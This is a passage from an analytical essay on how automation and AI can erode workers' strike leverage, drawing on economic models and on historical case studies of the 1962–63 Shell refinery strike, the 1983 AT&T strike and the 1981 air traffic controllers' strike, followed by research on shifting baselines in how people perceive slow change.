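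*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps, in which AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as an unbroken chain. In this model, steady improvement in AI produces uneven gains in productivity. For example, if a person has to check the work halfway through a process, there are two short chains, and that person can stop both. Once AI can do the check reliably, the process may become one long chain with no person in it who could stop it.

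Employers may also automate more where workers are strong. Presidente (2020) found that countries with more labour-friendly institutions invested more in industrial robots. The link was stronger in industries with large sunk costs, where an employer has invested in equipment it cannot move or resell and so has the most to lose from a stoppage. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, study the automation of jobs in which workers earn more than they could elsewhere, including through bargaining. If employers do target such jobs, chance and technical difficulty will not be the only things that determine when the tasks that give workers leverage are automated. But the evidence is mixed. *The robots strike back?*, which covers 14 European countries from 1992 to 2017, notes growing evidence that automation thrives where relations between employers and workers are cooperative.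 Presidente's correlation could partly reflect that, since countries with strong labour institutions often have such relations too.

### Wages that rise and then collapse

A similar pattern can appear across a whole economy, for a different reason. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) assume that all work consists of small tasks that vary in complexity. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one does little to make up for doing less of another. People can do every task, but machines can do only those below a complexity threshold that rises over time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives when machines can do them all.

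Each advance has two effects on wages. It makes the economy more productive, which raises them, and it crowds workers into the tasks that remain, which lowers them. Labour stays scarce until there is as much labour for each remaining task as there is capital for each automated one. If K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, this happens when the automated share of tasks reaches

(K/L) / (1 + K/L).

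That is one half when there are equal amounts of capital and labour, and ten elevenths, or about 91%, when there is ten times as much capital as labour.

Korinek and Suh work through the second case with tasks that depend strongly on one another. If wages are 1 when nothing has been automated, their formula gives about 2.4 when machines can do half of the tasks and about 6.8 when they can do 82%. Wages then drop to 4.4 at 87%, 1.6 at 90%, and 1 at 91%. In such an economy, wages would rise until machines could do about four fifths of the tasks, then fall by about 85% as machines became able to do another tenth.

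The model has no unions, strikes or bargaining, and wages in it depend on scarcity alone. It therefore describes the loss of marketplace power, while the workers at the plant lose power that comes from their position. Workers could lose either kind of power without losing the other. The result also depends on how fast capital accumulates. In one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, AI quickly automates a large batch of tasks but leaves many harder ones. Wages collapse, then recover once there is enough new capital to make labour scarce again. If the supply of hard tasks never runs out and enough of them remain, wages can rise forever. If machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse no matter how much people save.

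Assuming that tasks are complements does not by itself guarantee a sudden fall in wages. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds that when tasks are complements, the productivity and crowding effects cancel exactly in the long run, so wages stagnate instead of collapsing. When tasks can replace one another easily enough, automation may stop before it takes over every task, and wages keep growing.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AGI exists and computing power keeps growing. It separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay at a fixed level without its price soaring. Producing energy and maintaining infrastructure may be bottleneck work, while arts, crafts and hospitality may be supplementary. In the model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, alone or alongside people, and human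 labour adds to the output of computers instead of multiplying it, which is the same change as from the plant to the shirt workshop. People still earn wages, on average higher than before AGI, but labour's share of income approaches zero.

Everyone could then stop work at once, and the economy would lose only what their work added. Because that amount has a limit and the economy's size does not, workers' remaining leverage would shrink gradually as computing power grew. The sudden loss of leverage would have come earlier, when bottleneck work no longer required people.

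### The option to automate

Employers can benefit in wage bargaining from a machine they have not installed. *Automation, Bargaining Power* (Leduc and Liu, 2024) argues that the threat of automation weakens workers in wage negotiations and holds down pay even when the economy is strong. Its model adds robots to a standard theory of how employers and job seekers find each other. An earlier version, *Robots or Workers?* (Leduc and Liu, 2020), describes the steps. An employer with an unfilled job learns what automating it would cost and buys the robot if the cost is low enough. Otherwise it advertises, and if it finds a candidate, the two bargain over the wage. The employer has less to lose if they fail to agree, because it can keep the job open and perhaps automate it later.

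The option to automate also makes creating jobs more attractive, since an employer that cannot find a worker may still be able to use a robot. Low unemployment and slow wage growth can therefore occur together. In American data from 1985 to 2018, vacancies per unemployed person fluctuated about 40 times as much as real wages. The model reproduces that ratio, but without automation the ratio is only about 9.

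Leduc and Liu (2019), in *Are Workers Losing to Robots?*, use the model to estimate how automation affected the labour share, the part of income that goes to workers. In American business outside farming, the share fell from about 63% in 2000 to 56% in 2018. They calculate that it would have been about 59.5% had automation stayed at its long-run average, so automation accounts for roughly half of the fall. But they fitted the model to unemployment, vacancies, wages and productivity, without direct data on robots, so the estimate depends on how well the model describes the connections between those four. Declining unions, outsourcing and contracts that stop people from joining a competitor might explain part of what the model attributes to automation.

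*Automation Threat and Labor Market Power* (Byambasuren, 2025) provides more direct evidence from Germany. Byambasuren calculates that workers at an average German manufacturer receive 79 cents of each extra euro they produce. He finds that exposure to robots increased employers' power over workers in routine jobs in parts of East Germany where unions were weaker. Organisation may therefore protect workers for a while from a threat to their scarcity or position, which would further delay signs of the threat.

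Leduc and Liu's theory is about hiring one person at a time, but the option to automate can be worth much more in a strike. Suppose a worker does a task for 1 a day and an AI system could do it for 5. The employer would normally keep the worker, but would pay the 5 if a strike would otherwise stop output worth 100 a day. In their *Discussion* of Restrepo's work, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) argue that full automation may come slowly even after it is technically possible, because AI would cost far more than people at many tasks. This is a good reason to expect many jobs to last, but a weaker reason to expect workers to keep their leverage, because an employer can tolerate an expensive substitute for a few weeks. However, the system has to be ready before the strike begins, and connecting it to the rest of a business may take months.

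### Why pay and jobs respond late

A loss of leverage may not show up in the usual statistics for years. Even after the old contract stops protecting pay, custom slows its fall. People resent cuts in money wages, so employers usually prefer to freeze them and let inflation lower real pay. With inflation at 3%, a freeze lowers real pay by about 14% in five years. If a loss of leverage had reduced the real pay workers could win from 50 to 20, a freeze would take about 31 years at that rate to bring their pay down to the new level.

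Jobs can disappear just as quietly when a company stops replacing people who leave. If 8% of the plant's 100 workers left each year, their number would fall to 60 in about six years and to 30 in about 14. It would fall below 20 shortly after the nineteenth year, without any dismissals. The remaining workers would have known only secure jobs and, if they bargained as well as the table allows, rising pay.

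*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026) summarises a 2021 study by Wolfgang Dauth and others, which found that robots displaced manufacturing jobs in Germany without a comparable fall in total local employment. Services grew, and fewer young people entered manufacturing. This pattern is not universal. The same summary cites losses of jobs and wages in the American areas most exposed to robots, and gains in employment in Japan, where cheaper robots led firms to expand. Where the German pattern holds, the people who lose out are mostly those who would have joined the industry later, who have no vote in its unions and may never learn what they missed.

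Workers' own institutions can strengthen this effect. Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, found that German works councils reduced the risk that existing employees would lose their jobs when a plant adopted robots. Works councils exist to provide this kind of protection, but it also means that automation produces fewer redundancies to alarm people. The longshore unions that accepted machines in exchange for job security in the 1960s made a similar trade.

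Leduc and Liu offer another reason to expect automation to arrive through vacancies. Their model fitted the American data much worse when firms automated jobs that people already held than when they automated vacant ones.

Large changes in a person's work may not show up in payroll records. Gans gives the example of a software engineer who uses AI for documentation and routine debugging and spends the time saved improving a tool. Pay and recorded hours stay the same. If nobody else could do some of the old duties, the engineer may have given up a bottleneck task without any change in title or salary.

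Economic growth also hides a decline by raising people's incomes as their share shrinks. Suppose an economy doubles from 100 to 200 while labour's share falls from 60% to 40%. Workers' income rises from 60 to 80, and most of them will feel better off. Kulveit and colleagues use the term relative disempowerment for a future in which people keep considerable wealth but lose economic influence compared with AI systems, and they warn that prosperity could mask the change. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes a scenario in which GDP is 32% higher by 2030. In each of its scenarios, wages in cognitive occupations grow more slowly than they would without AI. Nobody can observe what those wages would have been, so people in those jobs might see only a modest rise.

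National statistics differ on whether labour's share of income has fallen. Kulveit and colleagues describe it as remarkably stable, at around 60% of American GDP for over a century, but the series that Leduc and Liu use falls by seven points in 18 years. The two measures cover different parts of the economy, and there is no obvious way to decide how much of a self-employed person's income is pay for labour. Readers could therefore find support for whichever trend they hoped for or expected.

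### Do new bottlenecks replace the old ones?

The history of technology is a reason to doubt that workers will run out of leverage. When machines have removed bottlenecks before, new ones have appeared, as they did on the assembly line. *The Race Between Machine and Man* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2016) includes this in its theory, in which automation reduces employment and labour's share, but the economy also creates new versions of tasks where people have an advantage. A plant with 82 machines will need someone to repair them, and if the managers can't, the repairers can stop the plant.

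This is a strong objection to any claim that automation must reduce workers' leverage in general. But even if workers as a class keep their power, each particular union could still lose its own suddenly. The repairers may work for the machine's manufacturer, in another town and with no union. They might take years to organise, and they may see no reason to use their position to help people who used to run the line.

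Whether new bottlenecks keep appearing also depends on what AI can learn. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs mostly recombine old basic abilities. For example, writing instructions for an AI system involves defining a goal, reading the result and deciding whether to try again, which people did long before AI. If machines acquire the basic abilities, they can do the new jobs too. Past waves of automation took over particular tasks and left most abilities to people, so they may be a poor guide to this case.

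Some bottlenecks could survive because people want a human to do the work. Thompson and colleagues mention athletes, whose struggle is part of what spectators pay for. Korinek and Suh mention priests and judges, and find that enough jobs of this kind could keep labour scarce even after machines could do every task. But a strike by athletes would not interrupt essential services such as electricity. And where only the law reserves a task for people, legislators could remove the workers' leverage by changing the law during a dispute.

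### Telling a gradual decline from a sudden one

The gradual and sudden paths should look different in individual workplaces. On the gradual path, workers contribute separately, so each absence should reduce output by about the same amount, and pay per worker should drift down as machines arrive. On the sudden path, tasks depend on one another, so a few absences should reduce output sharply, the remaining workers' pay should hold steady or rise, and employers should automate in batches. Comparing three strikes at the same plant, each some years apart, would best distinguish the two. Output losses of 100%, 60% and then 30% would support the gradual path, while losses of 100%, 100% and then almost nothing would support the sudden one.

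Existing research covers only parts of this. The studies of cashiers and job advertisements suggest that tasks within a job often depend on one another, but a whole plant may be organised differently. Leduc and Liu's estimates cover a whole economy, where workers' power can decline smoothly even if it disappears suddenly at each workplace. If 1,000 plants each crossed the threshold in a single day, with the dates spread evenly over 20 years, 50 would cross each year. Workers' average power to stop production would fall by five percentage points every year, although no workforce would ever experience a partial loss.

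That averaging works only if the dates are spread out. In Restrepo's analysis of the transition, as Thompson and colleagues summarise it, wages adjust smoothly if a shortage of computing power limits automation, and abruptly if AI's capabilities limit it. In the second case, one new system could take many employers past the threshold at about the same time. Offices that already run on software would probably cross it first, since a refinery or a port would still have to buy and install equipment.

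## Strikes that exposed lost strength: refineries, telephones and air traffic control

American oil refineries are a nearly ideal test of how strike power disappears, because their workers struck the same plants several times over 25 years. In 1952 they stopped a third of the country's refining capacity, but ten years later Shell ran three refineries without its strikers. Other people also kept services running when air traffic controllers struck in 1981 and telephone workers struck in 1983. Machines had taken over much of the strikers' work in only two of these disputes, though, and the telephone workers won a fairly good contract.

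### The refineries

Refinery workers owed their strength mainly to their place in the supply chain. Priest (2018) explains in *Cat Crackers and Picket Lines* that a company that lost the output of one oil field could usually find crude elsewhere, but a large refinery processed oil from many fields, so a stoppage at a single plant could disrupt the market. Shutting down and restarting a refinery was also slow and dangerous. The first industry-wide strike, in 1945, led President Truman to have the Navy seize the refineries, and the workers received an 18% raise. In 1952, during the Korean War, an alliance of unions struck for a month. Although the strike left out the Californian plants that directly supplied the war, it stopped a third of national capacity and won a 15% raise.

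By the mid-1950s the main union, which became the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers (OCAW) in 1955, had also won a say in how refineries organised their work. An operator who found a fault in his area, for example, had to call a welder or an electrician instead of fixing it himself. Companies regarded such rules as a way to keep unneeded workers on the payroll, but put up with them because the union could shut the refineries down.

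Refineries then needed fewer people, because remote and automatic controls, computers and better sensors left operators with fewer gauges to read and valves to turn. Priest traces this change back to the First World War, but writes that the results did not persuade managers that many operators were redundant until the late 1950s. From 1958 the companies cut jobs, gave large repairs to outside contractors and told operators to do more of the maintenance. Shell's complex at Deer Park, near Houston, had 3,000 workers before the cuts and 1,500 by 1963, according to *Labor Pains*, Texas Monthly's 1978 profile of the union there.

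As the minimum crew needed to run a refinery shrank, the law increased the number of people who could stand in for strikers. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 allowed companies to classify more employees as supervisors, which took them out of the union's bargaining unit, and the oil companies made great use of this.

Two companies learned before Shell did that they could run refinery units without the strikers. In 1959 workers struck three Standard Oil of Indiana refineries over a plan to assign jobs across craft lines, and managers restarted several units with engineers, clerks and supervisors. Gulf Oil did much the same at Port Arthur, Texas, two years later. Priest's account of the four disputes shows how quickly strikers lost leverage.

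| Dispute | Who ran the plants | What kept running | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952, much of the industry | Nobody at the plants that closed | A third of US capacity stopped | 15% raise after a month |
| 1959, Standard Oil of Indiana | Engineers, clerks and supervisors | Several units | After 191 days, the company could assign some work across crafts |
| 1961–62, Gulf Oil, Port Arthur | 600 supervisors and technical staff | Part of the refinery | After six weeks, contractors could do many maintenance jobs |
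| 1962–63, Shell, three refineries | Supervisors, engineers, researchers, accountants and secretaries | Close to full capacity within three months | 5% raise at two sites, about 890 fewer jobs, looser work rules |

The Shell strike began in August 1962, when about 5,200 workers walked out at Houston, at Norco in Louisiana and at Wood River in Illinois. They belonged to different unions, which had been coordinating their bargaining since 1959, and Shell was surprised that they struck together. Shell (1962) told its staff that the unions wanted to ban contractors from any work employees could do, ban the combining of jobs, and require notice and negotiation before any cut in the workforce. Pay was a secondary issue except at Wood River. Monroe Spaght, the company's president, said Shell was defending its right to manage.

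At first the strike shut down all the plants, as earlier strikes had. Shell reported that by the seventeenth day staff had restarted a substantial part of the work at every site. If the unions had settled in the first few days, they could have believed that they still had the power they had in 1952, because no one could see that they had lost it until the strike had lasted for weeks.

Output then kept rising. In early October Shell told supervisors that Norco was at its full capacity of about 120,000 barrels a day, and that Houston's catalytic cracker, a major unit, had taken in more oil than ever before. Two weeks later Shell called Norco's rate a record. According to Shell, Houston processed an average of 130,338 barrels a day in October. By 19 November every unit there was running and the rate was 140,000, about 7% above the October average. The replacements worked 12-hour shifts seven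 days a week. Priest concludes that the refineries were near capacity with half the usual number of people.

Most of these figures come from bulletins that Shell wrote to keep up morale among the staff doing the strikers' jobs, and union officials suspected at the time that the company was exaggerating. The claims also need careful reading because they could carry large exceptions. Shell announced, for instance, that one group of chemical units had made more resin in October than ever before, but it excluded periods when the units had twice as many people.

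Accounts of the Wood River strike conflict. According to *The Sixties*, a local history based on newspaper reports, the strike closed the refinery completely for two months, and supervisors then got it only partly running. Shell said in an early bulletin that the refinery was partly open within weeks, and by early October it claimed output of 125,000 barrels a day. But in November Shell admitted that one of the refinery's catalytic crackers had been out of service since the strike began. In both accounts, the refinery restarted without the strikers months before they settled, and that matters most for their bargaining power.

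Running the plants this way caused problems for Shell. The company postponed exploratory drilling, cut its advertising severely and stopped buying cars and office equipment to conserve cash. Its technical specialists, who were working shifts in the plant, complained that they could not keep up with their own fields. But Shell could hold out for longer than the strikers could live on their savings.

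Wood River's unions settled first, and Norco's followed in February 1963. Shell (1963) described the 5% raise at Norco as the established industry pattern, so six months on strike had won the workers no more than others were already getting. The Houston workers held out until August, almost a year after the walkout. An international federation of oil unions had threatened strikes in Venezuela and Trinidad to cut off Houston's crude, but Priest points out that the refinery got most of its oil from Texas and Louisiana. OCAW won limits on how much maintenance operators had to do and called the agreement honourable, but in Priest's judgement the union had lost its most effective bargaining tool.

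### The telephone strike

In August 1983 about 675,000 workers struck American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), which ran most of the country's telephone network. In *Economy improves; bargaining problems persist in 1983*, an official review of the year's negotiations, Ruben calls it the largest stoppage since the steel strike of 1946. Members of the biggest union, the Communications Workers of America (CWA), stayed out for 22 days.

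The unions had negotiated larger raises in the two previous national contracts, along with payments for workers who lost jobs or status to new technology. By 1983, though, switching equipment connected nearly all calls without an operator. *The Line You Have Reached... Disconnect It!* (Cabins, 2010), a radical account written soon after the strike, cites press reports that 97% of basic telephone service was automated, and adds that AT&T had some 250,000 managers to cover the rest. The company was also due to break up on 1 January 1984 to settle a government antitrust case, and nobody knew how many jobs would survive.

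The Christian Science Monitor's *Automation turns job security into major union battle cry* reported that during the AT&T strike, people could reach friends and business contacts without much trouble, which pleased the public and worried the workers. If connecting calls had been AT&T's only business, the strike would have put almost no pressure on the company.

But AT&T still needed people to repair lines, install telephones and keep records, and managers worked shifts of 12 hours or more to cover this work. On 18 August Hurricane Alicia struck Texas and damaged much of the network there. APWU's *Labor History* (2025), a postal workers' union's account that counts the strike as a success, argues that the decline in repairs and installations forced the company to listen. Cabins puts more weight on clerical work. The breakup required a mass of data processing by the end of the year, and callers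 could not see the backlog growing. Some of the disruption came from sabotage rather than missing labour. Pacific Telephone reported 227 acts of sabotage in California alone, so it is hard to say how much the walkout would have achieved by itself.

The settlement raised the top rate in each pay grade by 5.5% at once and by 1.5% in each of the next two years, plus cost-of-living adjustments. Cabins puts the total at 16.4% over three years, well below the 28.5% that workers at a rival, GTE, had won the year before. But 1983 was a bad year for most unions, and large private settlements reached in the first nine months of 1983 raised wages by an average of only 1.7% in their first year. AT&T also dropped its demand that workers pay more towards their health insurance.

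The unions did less well on job security, which had been their main goal. They got retraining, severance payments and a longer period of protected pay for people moved to lesser jobs, but AT&T remained free to lay workers off. A spokesman for the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, called the contract a landmark, while an official at its own training centre dismissed the excitement over retraining as puffery. AT&T was growing and highly profitable, so it might have offered decent raises without a strike.

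The telephone workers could no longer shut down the telephones by striking, but they still had some leverage. Part of it came from the harm they could do to the company by delaying the paperwork for its breakup, and that part ended once the breakup was complete.

### Air traffic control

The controllers' first job action succeeded. They founded the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO) in 1968, after their weekly overtime had more than doubled in about a year. To keep traffic moving, they had been spacing planes more closely than the rules allowed. That summer they followed the rules, which slowed traffic for nearly two months. According to The Nation's *Winging It*, a review of Joseph McCartin's history of the union, the slowdown forced the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to reduce compulsory overtime and to collect the union's dues from members' pay. Labor Notes'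 *Pulling Clues From the Wreckage of PATCO*, which reviews the same book, notes that a minority of well-placed controllers was enough to force these concessions.

Staying away from work was less effective. In 1969 about 450 controllers called in sick for two days, and the FAA withdrew its recognition of the union. In the spring of 1970 about 3,000 called in sick for about three weeks. As many as 90% were absent at some facilities, but the courts ordered them back and they won no concessions. The FAA fired around 100 local leaders and suspended most of the other participants. It had already begun drafting plans to replace absent controllers.

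The union recovered through unusual luck. Port unions allied with PATCO refused to load American grain for the Soviet Union. President Nixon wanted both the grain deal and working-class votes in 1972, so he agreed to rehire all but one of the fired controllers. Other controllers took this as proof that they could defy the government and keep their jobs. Labor Notes calls the lesson partly illusory, since PATCO had lost its own fight and stronger unions had rescued it. By the mid-1970s the union had grown from about 3,000 members to nearly 15,000.

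Automation had done little to weaken air traffic controllers' bargaining power before their 1981 strike. *Turbulence in the Tower*, Magnuson's report for *Time* from the strike's first week, quotes a controller who complained that the centres had hardly any automation in 1970. The FAA gradually installed automated radar afterwards, partly because of the controllers' protests. Directing planes still required trained people in 1981, but the union's members underestimated how many there were outside the union. FAA managers had usually worked as controllers, and the armed forces had about 10,000 controllers of their own.

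In 1981 PATCO, the air traffic controllers' union, asked for a $10,000 raise for every controller, a four-day week and earlier retirement. Its president, Robert Poli, set a strike deadline for June, but a count found that fewer than the 80% of controllers required by the union's rules would walk out. He accepted a government package worth about $40 million, but 95% of the members voted it down. The union's new demands would have cost $681 million by the FAA's estimate and about $500 million by the union's.

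By then the government had little room to offer more. PATCO had endorsed Ronald Reagan for president in 1980, and Democrats in Congress had obtained a letter in which the union's lawyer set out what it wanted in return. According to The Nation, any further concession would have looked like a reward for the endorsement. The endorsement had also raised the controllers' hopes. In *Turning Point*, Rathke quotes McCartin's view that each side believed what it wanted to believe about the bargain.

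About 13,000 controllers went on strike on 3 August. Federal law forbade the strike, and Reagan gave them 48 hours to return or lose their jobs. The FAA staffed the towers and radar rooms with some 3,000 supervisors and 2,000 non-striking controllers, and military controllers were to follow. Airlines flew 65% of their scheduled flights that Monday and 83% by Thursday.

These figures overstate how capable the replacements were. At the end of the week, the FAA ordered the 22 largest airports to cut their schedules to 50% for at least a month. It also required much longer gaps between planes, and officials admitted that traffic might have to stay below its old level for up to 21 months. The strikers had expected that the government would have to either pay them or shut down air travel. Instead, it ran fewer flights with the people it had.

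The government then spent years and a great deal of money avoiding a settlement. It fired about 11,000 strikers, and the labour relations authority stripped PATCO of its union status in October. According to Rathke, breaking the strike cost more than $2 billion, roughly three times what the FAA estimated the union's demands would cost. UTA Libraries' *The 1981 PATCO Strike* (2021) describes a shortage of controllers that lasted into the presidency of George H. W. Bush, and a former controller from Jacksonville recalled that those who had stayed worked 50 to 60 hours a week for years. To recruit and keep replacements, according to Labor Notes, the government gave them much of the pay and shorter hours that the strikers had wanted.

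An airline facing the same losses might well have settled, but the government was not running air traffic control for profit. Officials worried that a victory for PATCO would encourage postal workers and other federal employees to strike, so they were willing to accept far greater losses than this one dispute justified. The controllers could not have learned this by estimating how many flights a strike would stop.

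### How employers learned from one another

Gulf and Shell already knew that supervisors could run a refinery during a strike, because Standard Oil of Indiana had tried it first. An employer's doubt that it can operate without its workers can protect them even after they have lost their leverage, as long as finding out is expensive. But refineries are similar, so when one company pays for a test, its competitors learn most of what they need to know for free. Priest writes that the 1959 strike emboldened Standard's competitors to take a harder line.

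Refinery companies gradually learned to operate without the strikers. Standard ran several units, Gulf ran part of a refinery, and Shell set out to bring three whole refineries back into full production. Each strike gave more engineers and supervisors practice at the strikers' jobs, and they improved. In 1969, when OCAW called its first industry-wide strike since 1952, companies again kept their plants going with salaried staff. In 1988, Mobil's manager at Torrance, California, announced that about 300 non-union employees would run the refinery and cited the company's record during the three-month strike of 1980 as evidence that this was safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2,000 Mobil Refinery Workers Walk Out in Three-State Strike*. The strikers disputed that. In 2015, Shell again began restarting Deer Park without union labour.

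Unions could watch these tests too, but the results were open to interpretation. In 1959 and 1961, managers had run only part of a refinery, at one company at a time. A union could reasonably have concluded that it needed to strike several plants at once, which is what Shell's unions did.

The controllers' strike taught employers that the public might accept the dismissal of strikers. According to McCartin, private employers had long avoided dismissing strikers, even where it was legal, because nearly everyone thought it unacceptable. Reagan did it publicly, and polls suggested that the public supported him by almost two to one. Donald Devine, who ran the federal personnel office, said executives had told him the government's example helped them cut costs in their own companies. UTA Libraries cites official findings that 15% of employers facing strikes hired or threatened to hire replacements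 in 1985, and 25% in 1989.

The controllers' strike does not fully explain why employers began replacing strikers. In July 1983 the copper company Phelps Dodge used supervisors to keep some production going during a strike of 2,400 workers, then began hiring replacements. Labor Notes counts it among the employers who followed Reagan's example. But Phelps Dodge had been losing money and had asked its unions to reopen their contracts more than a year before the strike, and about half of the copper industry's workers were laid off. Supervisors had also been running oil refineries during strikes for more than 20 years.

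### What the unions believed beforehand

These unions may have expected to win, gambled on poor odds, or struck because they expected their position to get even worse.

That last motive can be rational. Suppose a union's members would lose 30 by striking and gain 100 if they won. They have a 40% chance of winning this year, but expect new equipment to reduce it to 10% in three years. A strike now would gain them 10 on average, while a strike in three years would lose them 20, so the union should strike now even though it will probably lose.

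Shell's workers seem to have been in roughly this position. Priest writes that OCAW already sensed its power slipping, and most of the union demands that Shell listed in the first week were attempts to stop the company from doing what Standard and Gulf had won the right to do. In a 1999 interview, Johnny Garrison, an officer of the Houston union, said of the job changes, "It had to stop," though people looking back often remember their decisions as more considered than they were.

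The union still appears to have underestimated Shell. Union officials doubted the company's production figures, and strikers realised only gradually that they were losing. Habit may also have played a part. Roy Barnes, a Shell worker who later led the Houston local, recalled that both sides used to assume there would be a strike and that the company would endure it. In the 1970s he believed, much as Hicks had, that unions that never strike wither, a belief that gives leaders a reason to strike whether or not they expect to win.

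In March 1983, before the telephone strike, a special CWA convention adopted long-term goals based on an 18-month study by the union's Committee on the Future. The goals emphasized retraining members for an uncertain future. The union knew that technology threatened its members' jobs, but this does not show that its leaders had worked out how little a walkout would interrupt calls. Still, Cabins writes that they did not expect a strike until it had almost begun, and the president of a smaller union claimed that management had forced it. Neither account suggests a union that was sure it could bring the company down.

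The controllers are the clearest case of misjudgement. Magnuson's colleagues at *Time* interviewed strikers in the first week, and nearly all predicted that the government could not replace them. One asked where it would find 13,000 controllers before the economy sank. Another, with eight years' experience, admitted that he had thought Reagan was bluffing. The strikers had some reason for their confidence, since the government had fired controllers in 1970 and then taken them back. It had also sent troops into post offices during an illegal postal strike that year but dismissed no postal workers.

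PATCO tested its strength with a rule that 80% of controllers must be ready to walk out. The rule measured the union's organisation, but the outcome of the strike depended on how many flights other people could handle and how long the government would tolerate the disruption. On Magnuson's figures, the 13,000 strikers were about 74% of the country's 17,500 controllers, so the union may not have met even the 80% threshold.

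It is less clear that the controllers had lost any strength. Their one great success was the 1968 slowdown, when they stayed at their posts and the FAA could not easily replace them. When they stayed away from work in 1970, they failed to win. They may have mistaken the power to slow traffic for the power to stop it. If so, the 1981 strike exposed a weakness they had always had.

### The strikes that unions won or never called

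Studying only famous defeats suggests that unions overestimate their strength. The refinery workers' other disputes give a different picture. They suffered a humiliating defeat in California in 1948, before the new controls had made much difference, but this did not mean they had lost their strength. Priest writes that they learned from the defeat how to plan a strike, and four years later they won 15%.

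OCAW still had some bargaining power after 1963. It arranged for all its oil contracts to expire together, and its 38-day strike in 1969 won an end to workers' contributions to their pensions. The threat of a strike evidently still worked against some of Shell's competitors, though no longer against Shell. In 1973 several major oil companies agreed to joint committees on health and safety because they did not think the issue was worth a long strike, but Shell refused and defeated the union again after a strike of several months.

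The 1980 strike is another mixed case. According to the World Socialist Web Site (2015), most of the 100 companies involved claimed that supervisors could keep their plants running, but three refineries, one in Ohio and two in Wyoming, had to close. The site is openly partisan, but these closures are specific enough to check. The workers won a dental plan and a raise that matched high inflation. Even 20 years after the first tests, companies evidently differed in how well they could cope without their workers.

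The largest gap in the record concerns unions that judged their weakness correctly and did not strike. In 1978 Roy Barnes negotiated for 330 workers at the Olin Corporation's fertiliser plant in Pasadena, Texas. According to Texas Monthly, he knew that the plant was too small to affect the company's profits and that Olin could easily hire strikebreakers. The workers first asked for a raise of $1.25 an hour, and Barnes privately hoped for 85 cents. After all-night talks, he recommended 75 cents. About a dozen workers voted against it, and nobody went on strike.

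## How people miss slow change

The unions at Shell and in air traffic control had years to notice that other people could do their members' work. Ecologists and psychologists have studied how people miss changes like this, though their research was on fish, birds, weather and coloured balls, not strikes. They describe two mistakes that are easy to confuse. One is forgetting what used to be normal, which leads people to underestimate how much they have lost. The other is believing that old conditions still hold, which leads people to expect too much of the present. A union making the second mistake may call a strike it cannot win.

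### Shifting baselines

The marine biologist Daniel Pauly named this kind of forgetting in a short 1995 essay, *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries*. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal and measures losses from there. The stocks are smaller when the next generation starts work, and it takes that lower level as normal. A shifting baseline is a standard of what is normal that moves with slow change, so people don't notice the change. If a stock shrinks by 20% during each of three successive careers, no scientist sees more than a fifth of it disappear, but almost half is gone by the end.

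Later researchers separated two processes that could produce this result. In generational amnesia, older people know what has changed but do not pass it on. In personal amnesia, people who lived through a change come to believe that things were always as they are now. After Shell halved its workforce at Deer Park, a recruit who took the smaller workforce as normal would show generational amnesia, and a veteran who came to believe it had always been that small would show personal amnesia.

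### What one generation fails to tell the next

The evidence for generational amnesia is extensive but crude. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies from 30 countries that compared people by age or experience. Of their 77 comparisons, 64 had a clear direction, and in 55 of those, older people had a higher standard of what was normal or reported more decline. The pattern was strongest for fish and other natural resources (22 of 23 comparisons) and weaker for climate (24 of 31).

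*Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* reports that 73% of the older fishers who hauled nets from the beach at Arraial do Cabo in Brazil recognised that one species of shark had been overfished. Beginners also knew that the shark was hard to find, but they thought it was naturally rare there.

Many of the studies in the review asked people how much conditions had changed. A 60-year-old has lived through more change than a 25-year-old, so they can give different answers and both be right. Soga and Gaston counted only the direction of each result, not its size or statistical significance. They also suspect fisheries researchers who found no effect of age sometimes failed to publish. None of the studies followed the same population over time. Older people may also misremember the past as better than it was, though Soga and Gaston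 doubt this explains much, because almost all the studies took place where the environment was getting worse.

Comparing memories with records avoids some of these problems. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (Jones, Turvey and colleagues, 2020) used online questionnaires to ask the British public about ten species of birds. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020), older people's memories of how common the birds were when they were 18 matched the biological data better than younger people's did. If memory simply faded, we would expect the opposite, because the older people had to think back much further.

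But in interviews with 44 professionals and volunteers who monitor or manage birds in England, experience had no significant effect on their estimates of the present, highest or ideal numbers of six species. This may be because they work with survey data and depend less on memory. If so, a union's research staff might be less prone to generational amnesia than its members, provided somebody has kept the relevant records.

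Staff turnover would make this forgetting faster in a workplace than in a fishing village. If 8% of a workforce leaves each year and the employer replaces them, about 19% of those who took part in a strike will still be there 20 years later.

### Forgetting within one lifetime

Personal amnesia has much less support. Anthropocene Magazine mentions only a few participants in the bird survey who knew how common the species were now but remembered no change. Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, looked for it in Qunli New Town, a recently built district of Harbin, China. Conditions there had worsened and then improved. The river had 79 fish species in the 1970s, 34 in 2000 and 64 by 2020.

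Gao and colleagues surveyed 1,018 people and compared their answers with official records of green space, water quality and fish species. Most people described the changes correctly. But some who had lived through both the area's decline and its recovery reported only improvement. This fits personal amnesia, though it could also mean that they never noticed the decline. Almost a third of respondents said they paid little attention to their natural surroundings when they visited them.

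How long people had known the place predicted their knowledge of its past better than their age did. The same may be true at work, where a 35-year-old with 15 years in a plant could know more about its past than a 55-year-old hired last spring. But people who had lived in the old town or often visited it knew less about present conditions than others did. Some had no reason to go there once the farms, factories and friends were gone. A union veteran could likewise remember exactly how a strike closed the plant in 1952 and know little about the control room that opened in 1960.

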